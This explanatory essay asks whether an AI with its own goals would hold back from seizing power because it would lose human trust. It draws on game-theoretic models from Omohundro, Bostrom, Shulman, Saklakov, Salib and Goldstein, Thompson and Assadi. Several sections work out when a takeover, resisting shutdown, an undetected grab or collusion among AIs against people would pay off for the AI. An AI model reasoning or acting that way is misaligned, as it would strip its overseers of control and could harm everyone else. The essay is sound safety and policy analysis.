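# Trust and reputation as resources an AI would lose by seizing power

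## What trust and reputation are, and how they differ from resources that can be taken

Some resources remain useful when taken by force, while others lose much of their usefulness. A captured power station still makes electricity if the new owner can find fuel and people to run it. Someone who seizes a chain of shops gets the buildings, the stock and the customer list, but the customers may stop buying. Their habit of paying in advance and not checking every invoice depends on trust in the owner, which doesn't transfer with the property.

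The difference between trust and resources that can be taken affects whether an AI with its own goals would have a reason to leave power in human hands. Such an AI might benefit from people as suppliers, workers, lenders, or officials who grant it access. If it seized control, taking it against their will by force or fraud, it could lose the trust that made those dealings easy. Some writers therefore expect such an AI not to seize control even when it might succeed. Others expect it to cultivate trust only while it is weak and to stop acting trustworthy once it is strong, which is known as the treacherous turn.

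### Resources that serve any owner

The worry that an AI would seize power starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless explicitly counteracted. His example is a robot that values only winning chess games. Even this harmless-sounding goal gives the robot a reason to break into computers, since more computing power would let it search further ahead. It also has reasons to rob banks, since money would buy it books and tutors, and to resist being unplugged, since it would then win no games.

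In a conference talk on the same argument, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. Having more of these helps with almost any goal, and a typical goal includes no concern for whom the system hurts in getting them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as the ways of getting what others hold. This treats trade and theft as routes to the same thing. That seems right for energy and matter, since a stolen joule does the same work as a purchased one. It fits the chess tutor less well, because a robot that robs a tutor will probably not get good lessons that way.

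In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states the claim more carefully. He argues that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Together, these claims mean we can't assume that an intelligent AI would want little, or would want what people want. Bostrom also argues that a resource's value depends on what its owner can turn it into, and that an owner with mature technology could turn matter, space and free energy into almost anything. Even an AI that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32.

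The phrase "wide range of situations" matters because Bostrom's most sweeping conclusions about acquisition concern an agent without serious rivals, and he grants that other powerful agents complicate them. He also observes that an agent can miss out on good deals if potential partners don't trust it to keep its side. So under instrumental convergence, an agent with partners worth having has reason both to get more resources and to be the sort of agent others will deal with. When these conflict, choosing between them requires comparing how much each is worth to the agent, which the thesis doesn't specify.

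### Assets tied to a relationship

Some assets are worth much less outside a particular relationship. Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, calls an asset specific when it cannot be moved to other uses or users "without loss of productive value". The textbook case is Fisher Body, which built plants to make car bodies for General Motors. The plants were worth more with General Motors as the customer than with anyone else. Williamson also counts skills that workers pick up on one job, sites next to a particular customer, and brand names as specific assets.

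Specificity leaves buyer and supplier largely stuck with each other. Many suppliers may compete for a contract at the start, but once one of them has built the special plant, each side can exploit the other's lack of alternatives. Williamson's overview for students, also called *Transaction cost economics* (2009), explains that both sides therefore look for continuity and for safeguards such as penalties, disclosure rules and arbitration. A supplier who foresees the danger and gets no safeguards charges a higher price to cover it.

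Trust fits this description very well in one respect. The confidence that a hospital's staff have built up in a particular diagnostic system is worth a lot in that hospital and less elsewhere, and nobody can sell it to a competitor. But when contracts over a specific asset keep failing, Williamson expects one firm to buy the other and run both stages under common ownership. That works for presses that stamp car bodies, which run as before under the new owner, but a forced merger may destroy the trust it was meant to secure.

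Williamson's work suggests that even a friendly merger can cause a loss of this kind. Suppose the buyer promises that the supplier will keep its own earnings, and that head office will step in only when both gain. The buyer now controls the accounts, and can shift costs and misreport results in its own favour. These promises are not self-enforcing, and Williamson uses this point to explain why one giant firm cannot reproduce everything that many small firms do. An AI that took control and then offered people the same terms as before would face a more severe version of this problem, because those people would already have seen it break a larger promise.

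### Trust, reputation, reliance and compliance

Trust is the willingness to depend on another party without constant checking, at the risk of loss if that party proves unreliable. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers adopts a similar definition in *Trust and Cooperation*, where trust is an intention to accept vulnerability because one expects well of the other party. Trust requires both the risk and the absence of constant checking. Someone who has nothing to lose doesn't need trust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out that, beyond some threshold, people trust others less the more they monitor and constrain them.

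Reputation is what others believe, from a party's past conduct, about how it will behave next. Trust is a readiness to act on that belief, and someone can hold the belief without being ready to act on it. For example, a bank may think a borrower perfectly honest and still want collateral on a very large loan. Reputation also spreads to people who have never dealt with the party, so an AI that wrongs one partner can lose the business of a thousand others, but only if they hear of it and believe it.

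Reliance is weaker than trust. Relying on something means planning on it happening, as people do when they set an alarm clock. The encyclopedia follows the philosopher Annette Baier in distinguishing the two by how people react to failure. Someone whose clock breaks is disappointed, while someone whose friend breaks faith feels betrayed. People comply when they do what someone demands because refusing would be worse for them.

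A threat can produce compliance. It can also produce reliance, since a prison governor can plan on the inmates turning up for roll call, and it can produce a reputation for toughness, though not for keeping promises. But a threat does not by itself produce trust in whoever makes it. Obeying out of fear does not make people willing to leave their savings, passwords or children with the party they fear. Whoever makes the threat must also keep checking, because people who comply only to avoid a penalty have a reason to shirk whenever they think nobody is looking. The governor therefore still needs guards to watch the inmates.

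Philosophers and economists disagree about whether trust that rests on self-interest is really trust. In one case from the literature, a Norwegian shipowner had a ship under repair in Amsterdam and no cash to pay the yard. A banker at Hambros in London lent him £200,000 over the telephone, without a contract or any paperwork. The sociologist James Coleman described this as trust. Williamson replied that the bank knew the shipowner and wanted his future business, so calculation explains the loan and the word "trust" adds nothing. Cohen (2014) argues in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* that trusting means relying on the other party's commitment, but that a person can decide to do so for calculating reasons. He adds that to the extent that someone insists on a contract that can compel performance, they are not trusting the other party.

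For the question of restraint, whether an AI can get the loan matters more than what we call the relationship behind it. An AI with a good reputation can borrow the £200,000 by telephone, while one without it has to go through lawyers or is refused. Baier still offers a useful test, which is whether a trusting relationship would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on to keep it going. Trust that depends on hidden untrustworthiness, or on one side's power to threaten, would probably fail. The banker's loan passes, since both men could have said openly that the shipowner would want to borrow again. An AI that keeps its word only because it benefits from doing so could also pass, but only while its partners can see that it will keep benefiting.

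### What the truster saves by not checking

If trust means checking less, its value should lie in the checking it saves. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models this idea. Two agents play a repeated game, meaning that they meet many times and can base each choice on past moves. Each gets 1 per round when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. Checking what the partner did reduces an agent's payoff by ε. An agent playing tit-for-tat copies the partner's previous move, so it has to check every round. A trusting agent plays tit-for-tat until the partner's good moves outnumber the bad ones by a set margin. It then cooperates and checks only with probability p, returning to tit-for-tat permanently if a check reveals a defection.

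With values that Perret and colleagues use (ε of 0.25, p of 0.25, a margin of three and fifty rounds), checking reduces tit-for-tat's payoff by 12.5. It reduces the trusting agent's payoff by 0.75 in the first three rounds and, on average, by about 2.9 over the other forty-seven. The trusting agent therefore loses nearly 9 less to checking, out of the 50 that unbroken cooperation would yield.

The model also includes an exploiter, which cooperates until it has earned trust and then defects in every round. A check catches it after four rounds on average. Even at the largest temptation payoff the model allows, 2 per round, it earns only about 10 in total, against roughly 46 for two trusting agents who keep cooperating. At the model's harshest payoffs, the truster loses 4 from the betrayal itself and, more surprisingly, almost 11 from the renewed checking afterwards. The loss from checking is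 so large partly because a wronged agent in this model cannot leave.

Perret and colleagues then let agents copy whichever strategies earn more. When the temptation to defect was strong, allowing trust-based strategies, including the exploiter, raised the overall rate of cooperation, and trusting cooperators were the most common type if checking reduced payoffs by a moderate amount. When checking reduced payoffs by a very large amount, agents who always defect became the most common type.

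The truster saves first, by not having to inspect everything. The trusted party then benefits through better terms, because partners who can inspect less will accept more deals at lower prices. This is Williamson's point about safeguards, viewed from the trusted party's side. An AI that lost its good reputation might still find trading partners, but their prices would include the cost of guards and auditors.

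### A repeated trust game

A simpler game shows when that loss outweighs a seizure. In each round, a truster decides whether to deal with an AI. If they deal, the AI can cooperate and gain 10, or grab and gain 100 at the truster's expense. If they don't, neither gains anything. The truster follows a trigger strategy, dealing in every round until the first grab and never again. An AI that grabs therefore gains 100 in that round and nothing afterwards.

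Comparing a lump sum with a stream of payments requires a discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a gain one round later is worth compared with the same gain now. Steady cooperation is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1−δ).

Restraint wins when 10/(1−δ) is greater than 100, which happens when δ is above 0.9.

| δ | Value of restraint | Value of a grab | Better choice |
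|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | about 67 | 100 | grab |
| 0.90 | 100 | 100 | equal |
| 0.95 | 200 | 100 | restraint |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 100 | restraint |

Cooperating for some rounds and grabbing later is worth a weighted average of the value of always cooperating and the value of grabbing now, so it can never beat the better of the two. A larger prize can change which is better. If the grab were worth 1,000 instead of 100, δ would have to exceed 0.99 for cooperation to be worth more.

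The discount factor reflects both patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose an AI values next round's gain at 99% of today's but sees a 10% chance each round that its operators will replace it. Its effective δ is 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891, which makes the grab the slightly better option. A very patient AI may therefore behave like an impatient one if it expects to be shut down soon.

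The truster's threat to refuse all further deals after a grab is believable. An AI that expects no further deals has nothing to lose by grabbing whenever it gets one, so a truster who expects this has good reason to refuse. The same reasoning also supports an outcome in which nobody ever deals with the AI, whatever the value of the discount factor δ. A high δ makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because people still have to start out willing to trust.

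The result depends on three assumptions. One is that neither side knows when the game will end. If both knew that round 20 was the last, the AI would grab in that round, because the truster could no longer reward or punish it afterward. The truster would foresee this and refuse to deal in round 20. Round 19 would then be the last round that counted, and the same reasoning would apply to it and to every earlier round, so the two sides would never cooperate.

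The truster must also be able to see what the AI did. Suppose only some grabs are detected, and an undetected one leaves trust intact. At δ = 0.95, the AI still does better by restraint if at least about 47% of grabs are detected. Below that rate it does better by grabbing, even though grabbing openly would be a clear mistake.

The last assumption, that victims can withdraw, is probably the most fragile when the other party is an AI that has just taken control. The AI gets zero in the rounds after a grab only if people can leave and stop providing their 10 per round. If it could still extract something from them, by force or because they had nowhere else to go, the grab would be worth more than 100. At δ = 0.95, grabbing becomes the better choice once the AI can extract a little over 5 per round, roughly half of what willing partners provided. An AI that could extract the full 10 would lose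 nothing by grabbing, at any discount factor.

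## The case for restraint while people are valuable partners

In the repeated trust game, every grab succeeded, but a real attempt to take control might fail. An AI that failed would probably lose its partners without gaining control, and this risk is the first reason for restraint.

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the drives Omohundro described are less threatening in an AI that could plausibly overpower humanity but couldn't be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to succeed, so it also has less motive to try. Its choice depends on whether it expects to gain more from cooperation or from aggression, given the chance that aggression fails.

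### How likely success would have to be

Suppose an AI values continued cooperation at 200, a successful seizure at 1,000 and a failed one at 0. An attempt that succeeds with probability q is worth 1,000q on average, which is more than 200 only if q is above 20%. An AI with a 15% chance expects 150 from attacking, so it cooperates, even though the prize is five times what it has now. In general, the chance of success has to exceed

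(cooperation − failure) / (success − failure),

where each word stands for the value of that outcome to the AI.

| Situation | Cooperation | Success | Failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 | 1,000 | 0 | 20% |
| People offer better terms | 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 50% |
| Peaceful work gives the AI nearly all it wants | 950 | 1,000 | 0 | 95% |
| Seizure destroys trust worth 600 | 200 | 400 | 0 | 50% |
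| The AI expects to lose half its gains from cooperation | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 10% |

Trust makes cooperating more valuable to an AI, because people offer better terms to an AI they trust. It also makes a successful seizure of power less valuable, because the AI would lose its willing partners.

Shulman suggested two ways to use this if nobody can build reliably safe AIs. One is to build systems whose demands for resources people could easily satisfy. Bostrom's AI with its 32 paperclips would still gain a little by taking more, but if peaceful work already gives it 95% of what it could get, even a 90% chance of successfully seizing power is too low to justify the attempt. The other is for people to commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. The commitment has to be credible, because an AI that doubts it will discount the 500 it has been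 offered.

### The motive to remove the off switch

An AI that expects people to switch it off has less to lose by fighting them. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, derives an exact condition for when this makes a takeover worthwhile. The AI in his model earns a reward r in every round, but in each round there is a probability p that people shut it down for good. It can instead take over at a one-time cost C, and from the next round on it earns r with no risk of shutdown. With a discount factor δ, the two policies are worth:

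- cooperation: r / (1 − δ(1 − p))
- takeover: δr / (1 − δ) − C

The AI gains by taking over if takeover is worth more than cooperation even after subtracting what the AI loses in the process. With δ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per round, cooperation is worth 50.25 rounds of reward and a takeover without losses is worth 99. The AI would therefore accept any loss below 48.75 rounds of reward. With δ at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, it would accept a loss of up to about 3.7 rounds.

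In the trust game, a patient AI held back because a grab ended its income, but in Saklakov's model a patient AI takes over because doing so protects its income. The results differ because Saklakov assumes that the AI earns just as much after the takeover as before, so people contribute nothing they could withhold.

Suppose instead that people's willing cooperation provides a share s of the AI's reward and stops after a takeover. At the same δ and p, a free takeover is worth 99(1 − s), which falls below 50.25 once s is more than about 49%. An AI that got half its reward from willing partners would therefore do better to cooperate, even if a takeover were free and certain to work.

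Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, a takeover that consumes no resources is worth attempting at these values only when its chance of success is above about 51%. If partners also provide a quarter of the AI's income, the required chance rises to about 68%. Both conditions are much stricter than the one in the original formula.

A lower risk of shutdown gives the AI much less reason to take over. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.1% per round raises the value of cooperation to about 91 rounds, and the AI would then give up only about 8 to take over. If people never shut it down, cooperation is worth 100 and a takeover that requires giving up nothing is worth 99, so the AI has no reason to take over. But this last result assumes that a takeover brings the AI only safety. An AI that could also use the extra land, energy and computers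 would still have a motive, as in the example where success was worth 1,000.

Saklakov argues that peace between people and an AI can be stable only if the AI would lose by fighting. If it would gain or break even by taking over, people who know this will try to shut it down first. People who fear an AI are also more likely to switch it off, which makes a takeover more attractive to the AI and gives people more reason to fear it.

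### Why conflict is the default

A lawyer and a philosopher have proposed a way out of this spiral. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in June in the *Virginia Law Review*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider an AI that can reason strategically and has goals partly in conflict with ours. The AI is also moderately powerful, meaning that it has some chance of escaping or ending human control but would run a real risk in an all-out fight.

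Under present law, such an AI would be the property of the company that made it. If the AI's goals overlapped with the company's by 40%, the company would have good reason to replace it with a system whose goals overlapped by 80%. The AI could foresee this, and if it resisted, courts, police and perhaps soldiers would side with the company. Salib and Goldstein therefore model each side as able either to attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or to ignore the other and pursue its own projects. For humans, shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals counts as an attack.

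| AI's payoff, then people's | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if both had held back.

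The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that striking first gives an advantage, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack does. They acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest game to escape.

Threatening the AI with punishment won't help, since it already expects deletion. Promising not to delete it might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose the law forbids deletion but lets people keep the AI working mostly for them, so the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

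If the prize for a one-sided attack fell from 5,000 to 3,999, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would do better to leave it alone, and then the AI would attack. Even when the payoffs make the arrangement worthwhile for both sides, every unit the AI gains under it comes from people, so they would always be tempted to take the protection back.

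### From a peace treaty to small contracts

Salib and Goldstein argue that no one could enforce the obvious solution, a treaty in which people and AIs promise not to destroy each other. If an AI broke the treaty by disempowering humanity, there would be no working court left, and perhaps no one to bring a case. The injured party would also be gone if people broke it by deleting the AI.

Ordinary contracts don't have this problem. An AI might agree to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own purposes. If the computer's owner took the vaccine and then refused to provide the time, a court could still order the owner to provide it. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make such contracts, to own what they earn, and to sue people who harm them or take their property. Fines could also begin to deter an AI that owned property, because a court could take some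 of it away.

They model a single sale as a much smaller prisoner's dilemma. Buyer and seller each get 1 if there is no deal and 3 if both keep their word. If one side cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A buyer who expects to be cheated won't pay, so the sale never happens. With an enforceable contract, the victim sues and the court orders compensation. After legal costs, both sides end up with 2, so a cheater gets less than the 3 from an honest sale.

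That still leaves a trade worth 3 competing with an attack worth 5,000. Salib and Goldstein's answer is that trade can continue, while a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade. If trade goes on for at least that long, the payoffs become:

| AI's payoff, then people's | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
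| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

An AI that expects people to trade now does better by trading too, since by seizing power it would give up a stream of income that only living and willing partners can provide. This is the strongest part of the argument for restraint, because it gives the AI a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on kindness or on a court being able to punish a takeover.

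The figure of 1,667 rounds is calculated without discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but with a discount factor of δ, a stream of 3 per round is never worth more than 3/(1−δ), however long it lasts. That exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, so for a less patient AI no number of rounds is enough. Even a perfectly patient AI would prefer to attack if it thought people had more than a 0.06% chance of shutting it down each round.

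This requirement is easier to meet when the two sides trade more often or gain more each time. If a round lasts a day, a δ of 0.9994 means valuing a gain a year away at about 80% of the same gain now, which doesn't seem extreme. If a round lasts a month, the figure is over 99%. If trade brings 300 per round instead of 3, δ only has to exceed 0.94. So the argument is strongest when an AI does a lot of business with people, and Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements.

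The way they count an attacker's earnings is also a problem. A player who attacks ends up with a total of 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade, whereas a real AI would presumably keep those earnings. In a simplified three-round version in their appendix, trade brings 4 per round, or 12 in total, while an attack in the last round leaves the attacker with a total of 10. If the attacker could add that 10 to the 8 it had already earned, it would end up with 18.

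This means that only the trade still to come restrains an AI. If it has completed two thousand contracts successfully and expects a hundred more, only those hundred give it a reason not to attack. Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds, and in a real economy perhaps nobody would know when trade would end. Even then, the AI would have to keep valuing future trade.

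Finally, even when trade is possible, each side does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. The more trade is worth in total, the less confident the AI must be that people will trade: 99.9% at 5,001, 50% at 6,000 and about 17% at 10,000. People need the same confidence in the AI. Salib and Goldstein recognise that both mutual attack and trade are possible outcomes, and think that law could help the two sides settle on trade. If people granted rights while they could still take an AI's work for nothing, they would be giving up something valuable, which would make their intentions more believable.

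### Whether reputation could do the job without law

In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview on his AI safety podcast, Daniel Filan asked why reputation couldn't support trade with AIs as it does online shopping, where most buyers never think about suing the seller. After someone stole his phone in Britain, going back to pursue the matter would have cost more than the phone. But a company that took his money for a flight and didn't provide one would have to worry about him telling everyone. Reputation seems well suited to frequent small trades with an AI.

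The payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's example of a small sale partly support him. Someone who cheats gains 2 immediately, then loses 2 in every later round if nobody will deal with them again. Without courts, honesty is the better choice when δ is above 0.5, which is an easy condition to meet. But detection matters, as it does in the trust game. If each act of cheating has only a one in ten chance of becoming known to later partners, δ must be above about 0.91.

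Salib agreed that the economy would function much worse without reputation, but he argued that reputation builds on law. Legal scholar Robert Ellickson's book *Order Without Law* describes communities that manage without courts, but Salib pointed out that these tend to be small, close-knit groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Someone who pays an unfamiliar merchant $6,000 for a home battery through Amazon relies on both the merchant's ratings and the ability to sue.

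Salib's more telling point was that, under present law, an AI's owner could take any money the AI earned and kept in a digital wallet, because the money would legally be the owner's. A spotless reputation might bring the AI customers, but it wouldn't protect what they paid. Salib asked Filan to imagine Apple being unable to enforce its large contracts or to complain when someone with its bank passwords took everything. An AI that expects to lose its earnings this way gains little from cooperating, however much its customers trust it.

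Reputation and contract law would mostly solve different problems. Reputation could give people confidence in an AI, especially one that serves millions under a single name and whose failures would quickly become news. Law would give the AI confidence that it could keep its earnings. Filan suggested that people keep informal promises in his own life perhaps 80% of the time, and that large businesses need something more reliable. That figure is only an impression, but it seems right that an AI would also need something more reliable before trusting its future to people's goodwill.

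Law and reputation can restrain an AI only before it seizes power, by making continued cooperation worth more than the AI could expect to gain by force. Once it has won, a court can't fine it, and a bad reputation won't hurt it unless it still needs customers.

### An AI with little to fear

There is some evidence that trade makes people less likely to fight. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. An older survey of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But in most of these cases neither side could easily get rid of the other, so this evidence is most relevant to AIs of moderate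 power.

As an example of restraint by a much stronger party, Salib told Filan that the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, but buys Guatemalan coffee instead because even an easy conquest costs something and trade works well. The example is awkward because the CIA organised the 1954 coup that overthrew Guatemala's elected president. The United States also has to consider how other countries would react, whereas an AI that had taken control everywhere would face no outside powers.

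When Filan asked about an AI that could be sure of winning, Salib agreed that the model doesn't cover it. An AI with "nothing to fear from humans" would do better by fighting than by leaving people alone, so there would be no prisoner's dilemma for contracts to solve. According to the article, if the first AIs that people consider for rights are already that strong, granting or refusing them makes no difference.

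An AI that is more than moderately powerful but not certain of victory might still hold back, but probably on worse terms for people. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side expects to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, so it should accept any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, it expects 76% from war and people expect 4%. A peaceful deal would still be better for both sides, but the AI would now insist on more than three-quarters of everything.

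People could improve those terms by making victory less valuable. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked, which they argue would hurt the AI much more than people. If war destroyed 60% of what the AI wanted instead of 20%, an AI with a 95% chance of winning would expect to get only 38% of what it wanted by fighting. But this would be deterrence by threat, and it would work just as well if there were no trust on either side.

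Partnership gives an AI a reason for restraint only as long as people offer something it can't get more easily elsewhere. Salib and Goldstein think this could last well after AIs surpass us at every task, because an AI might still gain by leaving less valuable work to people and using its own computing power for something better. They also accept that it might not last. In the first example, an AI needed a 20% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile, so one with a 15% chance would cooperate today. If its chance rose to 60% and people had nothing better to offer by then, the same calculation would favor attacking.

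## The case that even a much stronger AI would limit what it takes

An AI that was sure of winning would not have to fear a failed attack, but it might still leave people with a lot, for reasons that don't depend on their being able to fight back. People who lose everything stop producing, other AIs might start to worry about their own property, and sparing people might take so little of a powerful AI's resources that even a weak reason would be enough.

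### Why taking everything leaves less to take

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys. Thompson then supposes the AI is too strong for any government to punish. If it dealt with people only once, and they had already mined the zinc, it would take all of it.

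The AI has reason to behave differently if it will want more zinc later. Suppose people have 100 tonnes. The AI can take all of it, but people who have just lost everything have little reason to keep mining, so from then on it gets only 10 tonnes a year. Or it can take 50 tonnes every year and leave people enough to make mining worthwhile. Thompson calls this taxation, although people get nothing in return. If S is the full haul, T the yearly tax and s the yearly yield after a full theft, the AI does at least as well by taxing when

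δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With these numbers, taxing is worth at least as much to the AI as taking everything only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.56. At 0.9, taxing is worth 500 tonnes and taking everything is worth 190. If people would give up mining at any tax above 20 tonnes, δ would have to be at least 0.89.

Thompson takes this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, who in 1993 compared roving bandits with a stationary one. A roving bandit strips a village bare, because whatever he leaves will go to the next gang. A bandit who controls the village permanently will also collect from next year's harvest, so he takes a regular share and keeps other robbers out. Olson called this stake in everything the village produces an "encompassing interest".

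A stationary bandit needs very little trust from the villagers. They have to believe that he will take only his share of the harvest and leave them the rest, but they don't have to lend him money or believe he wishes them well. Thompson suggests that even an all-powerful AI might therefore limit itself to a fixed tax schedule or a maximum share, because people would produce more if they believed it would keep to the limit.

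### Leaving, or refusing to produce

People would be better protected if several equally strong AIs each controlled a different area, because people could then move some of their mining to an AI that stole less. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which a patient AI takes only as much as people will put up with before leaving. The same inequality applies, with s now standing for what the AI can still take after people leave. This protection disappears if the AIs collude or people can't move.

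Thompson's hardest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims on the same people. People know that it will steal any surplus, so they produce only enough to live on. The AI can then ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they will mine later. If the zinc would be worth 50 to the AI on delivery, and ignoring people is worth 40, it pays in advance as long as it values a delayed gain at least 80% as much as an immediate one. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The AI's strength helps enforce the deal, since people who took the payment and did no work would lose what little they had.

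This result depends on generous assumptions. One is that the AI can't take back its payment once the zinc arrives. Another is that trading with impoverished people brings the AI more than robbing them, though Thompson assumes the opposite in the taxation game. Trading is the better option only if people can cut their output to almost nothing, and an AI strong enough to rob them might also be strong enough to make them work. Thompson accepts that his reasoning is compatible with slavery. A patient AI would feed its slaves, treat their illnesses and educate them to the extent that this raised their output, and would avoid cruelty that lowered it.

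He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He expects a digital AI to be patient, since it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He also warns against proposals to make AIs safer by having them care only about the near future, because a short-sighted AI that gained power would have more reason to take everything.

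Patience protects people only while the AI can't replace them. Thompson expects an AI to leave the mining to people even if it is better at the work. But suppose it could spend 300 on machines that would get 60 tonnes a year from the same mines. At a δ of 0.9, taxing people is worth 500, and the machines are worth 300 after subtracting their price. At 0.99, taxing is worth 5,000 and the machines are worth 5,700, so the more patient AI replaces the miners.

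### Property and the fear of being next

Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to want human labour. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, makes an argument in *The case for AI property rights* that is meant to hold even if people live entirely off their land and shares. He argues that if AIs could also own property, they would come to depend on the system that protects it. A group of AIs that robbed people would weaken that system, and each of them would have to wonder whether it might be next. There would also be less to buy, because others would stop working and investing if they expected to lose what they made.

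Assadi uses Alaska as an example. He estimates its wealth, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take all of it, and could easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because an economic disaster would follow if Americans stopped trusting property rights.

Assadi gives war communism as a real example of this kind of disaster. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and eliminated private trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their population.

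Economic historians Harrison and Markevich (2012) confirm in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* that the collapse was enormous. Between 1913 and 1919, Russia's average income fell to a level not seen in Europe since the Middle Ages, and about 13 million people had died prematurely by the time recovery was under way. In 1917 average incomes were still no more than 20% below their pre-war level, so most of the fall came after the Bolsheviks took power. But the Civil War was fought in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the damage confiscation did. The state that emerged from the war also became an industrial superpower, though Assadi points out that it had accepted limited property rights again by then.

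Russia's grain supply before the revolution may be better evidence that people stop supplying others when they gain little by it. Russia exported 10 million tons of grain in 1913, and many expected this supply to feed the army and the cities once the First World War cut off trade, but it never reached the domestic market. Harrison and Markevich explain that, before war communism began, factories had switched to war production, so peasants found fewer goods to buy and sold less of their harvest.

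In Russia, though, the people whose property was at risk were also the ones doing the work. If AIs did all the work, robbing people wouldn't close any factories unless other AIs reacted to it. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs take it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. An AI then gains on average unless the theft raises its own chance of losing everything by more than h. If people own half of all wealth, that chance has to rise by more than 50 percentage points to deter the AI. If they own 1%, a rise of just over one point is enough. Assadi expects AIs to end up owning most property, so on this calculation his argument would get stronger as people became relatively poorer.

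### Whether AIs could rob people and still trust one another

Filan doubted that AIs would see people's fate as a warning, because the AIs doing useful work could agree to take the property of everyone who wasn't and still trust one another.

Assadi replied that every AI may become obsolete. Today's weakest working AI might have savings, and it would be in the same position as people once better systems replaced it. A rule that the useless lose their property would be bad for "anyone who's planning to retire at some point". This reply assumes that AI progress continues and that older AIs can't simply upgrade themselves. Filan thought AIs might be much easier to upgrade than people, and progress might eventually reach a limit.

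Even AIs that could never become obsolete might need weaker ones. Filan and Assadi discussed a world in which the best AIs do 60% of the work and weaker ones do the rest. If the best AIs robbed people, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher wages. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could respond by seizing the weaker ones' computers and running more copies of themselves, an option no human conqueror has had. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first. On this argument, people's safety depends on a threat that the weaker AIs make to protect themselves.

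Another objection is that robbing people might not damage an AI's reputation. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to a man taking eggs from a hen in his barn, which nobody would see as evidence that he is a thief. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds, in which case they wouldn't have to judge each other by past conduct.

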